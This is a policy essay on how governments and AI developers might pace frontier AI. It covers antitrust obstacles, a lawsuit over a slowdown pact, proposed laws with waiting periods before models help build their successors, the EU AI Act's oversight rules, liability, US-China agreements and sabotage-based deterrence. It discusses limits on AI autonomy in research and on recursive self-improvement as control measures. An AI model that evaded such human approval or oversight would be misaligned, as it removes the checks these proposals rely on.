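*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reaches the same view of the first version, provided that the developers also have no unspoken understanding. But that version does the least about defection. Felstead notes that the commitments, verification and consequences for cheating that could make a pause hold would also prove to a court that the rivals had an agreement.

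Good intentions may not protect an agreement between developers from antitrust law. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders, but developers who relied on this would risk years of litigation.

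That litigation began on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, when four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and so made the subscriptions less valuable, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and the subscribers cite this as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. Altman had replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver, and the subscribers cite this as proof of intent.

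The subscribers want three times their losses and a court order against the slowdown. If ten million of them had each lost $1 a month for a year, the tripled damages would be $360 million, which these companies could afford. The court order would be a greater threat to the limit, because it would forbid the companies from jointly maintaining it.

It is less clear than either side suggests whether developers need an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, thinks people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for exemptions and new regulations at the same time, though he was giving a personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration sees the request as an attempt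 to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Most of the unnamed antitrust specialists consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. A company can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room under existing law than the debate over a waiver implies. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the specialists, but their view is sensible for shared tests and incident reports. It is less convincing for a joint pause, because a favorable letter from the department doesn't stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. An article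 in Lawfare therefore suggests that Congress protect safety work specifically, as it already does when companies share information about cyberattacks.

A limit on AI authority would probably cause less trouble than a pause. Developers that agreed to have a person approve certain research decisions would be adopting a common safety standard without promising to produce less. But if the rule slowed them down a lot, a subscriber could make much the same complaint as about a pause.

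### What a law could add

A law would supply an enforcer and mostly remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Amodei, who would be bound by such a law, argues that society can't rely on companies to regulate themselves because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected that the evaluators in Amodei's first essay, unlike bank supervisors, were not backed by government penalties.

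Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises what Amodei now wants from Congress:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a model's release, its training or its internal use.
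3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable new model would have to wait before helping to improve later ones.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The first and third would mainly speed up detection. The power to block internal use could reduce the benefit of cheating, since a developer that won a secret race might be unable to use what it had built. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports that power but expects bitter arguments over each decision, because nobody can yet measure these risks well.

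Only the fourth principle directly limits AI authority. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. If a developer finished a new model every two months, each would become available for research at about the time its successor was ready, so the research would always run at least one model behind.

Forecasts suggest that a wait would cause only a modest delay. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. Lifland also assumes, generously, that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer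 could avoid the wait by dividing one large improvement into several small ones.

Lifland would rather cap the computing power that developers may use for AI research. A cap would slow progress even if a company's AI researchers became extremely fast, because they would still have to queue to run experiments. It would burden developers more than a wait would, which would make it harder to get through Congress.

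Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, and on Amodei's numbers a law would make the wait four to six times as long. A Reuters report in the Straits Times links the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says the 14 days may increase, but for now the difference is a rough measure of how much further one company would go if its rivals had to do the same.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Reason magazine, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), objects that the bill would cover AI that people already use. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, as a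 priority for the next Congress.

The narrower ban is a limit on AI authority, but it is hard to draft because it must define how much AI involvement is too much. AI already writes most of the leading developers' code, and Amodei describes a long spectrum between that and a model that designs its successor without any human understanding. The waiting period avoids this problem by restricting when a model may help, regardless of the kind of help.

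Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but President Trump could veto any of these bills, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. One of the academics Stanton interviewed expects a veto, while another thinks some Republicans may now cooperate. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues for working out the details anyway. Nobody has settled what pacing means or how to enforce it, and if an incident frightens politicians into acting, they will use whatever draft is available.

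The European Union's AI Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Companies must design these systems so that a person can understand, override and stop them, and the firms that use them must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, though a warning is unlikely to eliminate it.

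These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for most of the listed uses, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI in products covered by other safety laws.

The Act's oversight rules leave out the cases where the temptation to delegate is greatest. The Act does not apply to military AI or to research and development before a product reaches the market, so a developer could let a model run its research without approval and still comply. Alder and Birch could also drop their purchasing rule, because ordering garden chairs is not a high-risk use under the Act.

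### Making developers pay for accidents

Lawmakers could also let developers choose their own limits but make them pay for all the harm they cause. In the earlier example, that liability was enough to make Birch keep its website reviews.

Liability works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion takes a shortcut that adds a 0.1% chance of a $2 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer expects to lose at most $200 million, which is 0.1% of its worth.

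In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If the same shortcut had a 10% chance of causing a minor accident, an extra $18 billion in damages for each one would make up the missing $1.8 billion in expected damages. The developer could pay that, and would pay it before the disaster. But someone would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, and judges might reasonably refuse to award $18 billion based on a guess.

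Requiring developers to carry insurance could impose the cost even earlier. Long before anything went wrong, an insurer could charge more to a company that let agents act without approval. The insurer would also want to inspect the company, which would give embedded evaluators some of the influence they lack.

American nuclear operators have a stronger version of this. Federal law requires each to buy private insurance for its own plant. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator contributes, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor, so each has a financial reason to care how carefully the others work. A similar pool for AI would need each company to pay alone for a large first layer of coverage. If six developers split every bill equally, a careless one would pay only a sixth of the cost of its own accidents.

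Insurers do not seem eager to cover AI risks. They have few past accidents on which to base prices, and one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. A government could act as insurer of last resort, as governments have done for nuclear power, but developers would then have less to fear from causing an accident.

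The European Commission decided in 2025 to withdraw a proposed directive on AI liability. New EU rules on defective products cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. People harmed by such products will not have to prove that the maker was careless, but only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use the rules.

### Agreements between China and the United States

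A national law can't bind a foreign rival. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports the agreements that Amodei thinks the United States might reach with China and other authoritarian states, from easiest to hardest. The countries could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as building biological weapons. They could test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. Finally, they could limit the speed of recursive self-improvement.

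| Agreement | What the United States would have to do | What China would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ban narrow dangerous uses | Police its own developers by law | The same, including for models that anyone can download and alter |
| Test models before release | Let a body it doesn't control set some of the tests | The same |
| Limit self-improvement | Let China check research that it considers a national advantage | Let the United States check its research, and accept the limit while behind |

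The first agreement is close to what Oye called harmony, because neither government wants its citizens to have biological weapons. The last is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. If a state expected a decisive gain from cheating, it would need to be caught within months for the limit to hold.

Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. He compares the idea to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison works less well for the country that is behind. Two states with a thousand missiles each can both deter an attack, but if both must wait 90 days before using a new model for research, the leader keeps its lead. Amodei also wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China, which would widen that lead, so Chinese officials could fairly ask what they would get in return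 for accepting the limit.

Singapore has proposed a framework convention under the United Nations. In such a treaty, countries first agree on general aims and a way of meeting, and add binding limits later. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer contained no limits on chemicals, and the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. China and the United States could join a framework without giving anything up, so it would be easy to start, but countries could also easily fail to add binding limits. The Paris Agreement came 23 years after the 1992 climate convention, and it lets countries set their own emissions targets.

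### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a restraint that needs no treaty. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if those failed, eventually by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and argue that the great powers are already in this position. Among other things, they think a project in which AI improves itself with little human involvement would provoke an attack. If they are right, the threat of sabotage could enforce a limit on AI authority.

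Ordinary retaliation comes too late once a state has made a decisive gain, but a rival can use sabotage before that happens. Sabotage doesn't have to succeed every time to deter cheating. Suppose a state has a 50% chance of winning outright if it cheats and, as in the earlier example, cheats only if that chance is above 32%. A rival that could stop 36% of such attempts would lower the chance to 32%, so the state would not cheat.

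The rival would struggle to know when to strike, because a state can't easily see from outside how much of a foreign research programme people still direct. If it waits for proof it may be too late, and if it acts on suspicion it may bomb a data centre that was training an ordinary commercial model. The state it attacked would then have to decide whether to treat the strike as an act of war. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, and build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

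China and the United States would also each need confidence that they could still disable the other's data centres. But security measures that protect a developer from thieves also make sabotage a little harder, and a state could keep spare computing power underground. The threat of sabotage may deter a large, visible project for a few years, but it is much less suited to enforcing a permanent limit and is no use for checking whether a drone picked its own target.

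### The case against coordinated limits

Delay also harms people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If advanced AI would prevent a million deaths a year, a delay of 126 days would lead to about 345,000 more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would still be worth it if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by about 0.004 percentage points, or one in 23,000.

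That threshold is low for anyone who takes the danger seriously, but a delay might not lower the risk at all, for instance if developers wasted the time. A limit on AI authority should lead to fewer deaths than a limit on capability, since a doctor can still use a treatment that an AI system proposed and a person approved.

Others suspect that the leading companies want rules to keep out competitors. Suppose complying with a new law costs every developer $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend a fifth. Congress could exempt small developers and apply the rules only to the most capable models. The waiting period also does little for incumbents, because it holds back whoever has just pulled ahead. The suspicion is more reasonable when companies negotiate the terms privately, and a public law with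 hearings would address at least part of it.

Limits also give power to whoever enforces them. A government that can block a model for safety reasons could block one because its maker had annoyed the president, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests this danger is real. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Courts could enforce such a process, but slowly, and a developer could not recover six months lost to a bad decision. A narrow rule with a fixed number of days leaves officials less room for abuse than a general power to stop whatever looks dangerous.

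The hardest objection to answer is that limits give an advantage to whoever doesn't adopt them. If American developers slow down and Chinese ones don't, the United States could lose its lead without making the world any safer. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that American limits would slow China as well. Chinese companies learn from American models by training on their output (distillation), and may steal methods outright. If American models improve more slowly, Chinese companies have less to copy. Amodei would add export controls on chips, tighter security and a crackdown on distillation.

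This reply holds only while China is behind. Once Chinese developers caught up, they would have little left to copy, so an American law can safely delay development only for about as long as the lead lasts. A delay of a few months might be short enough. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so he wants the United States to pause AI research at once and use the time to seek a deal with China. If China refused and kept racing, he would want American developers to resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

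Members of an agreement could also restrict trade with outsiders, as members of the Montreal Protocol did. They could refuse to sell outsiders chips or buy their AI products. This would hurt a company that needs foreign customers much more than an army that stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, because the army benefits from using its drones, not from selling them.
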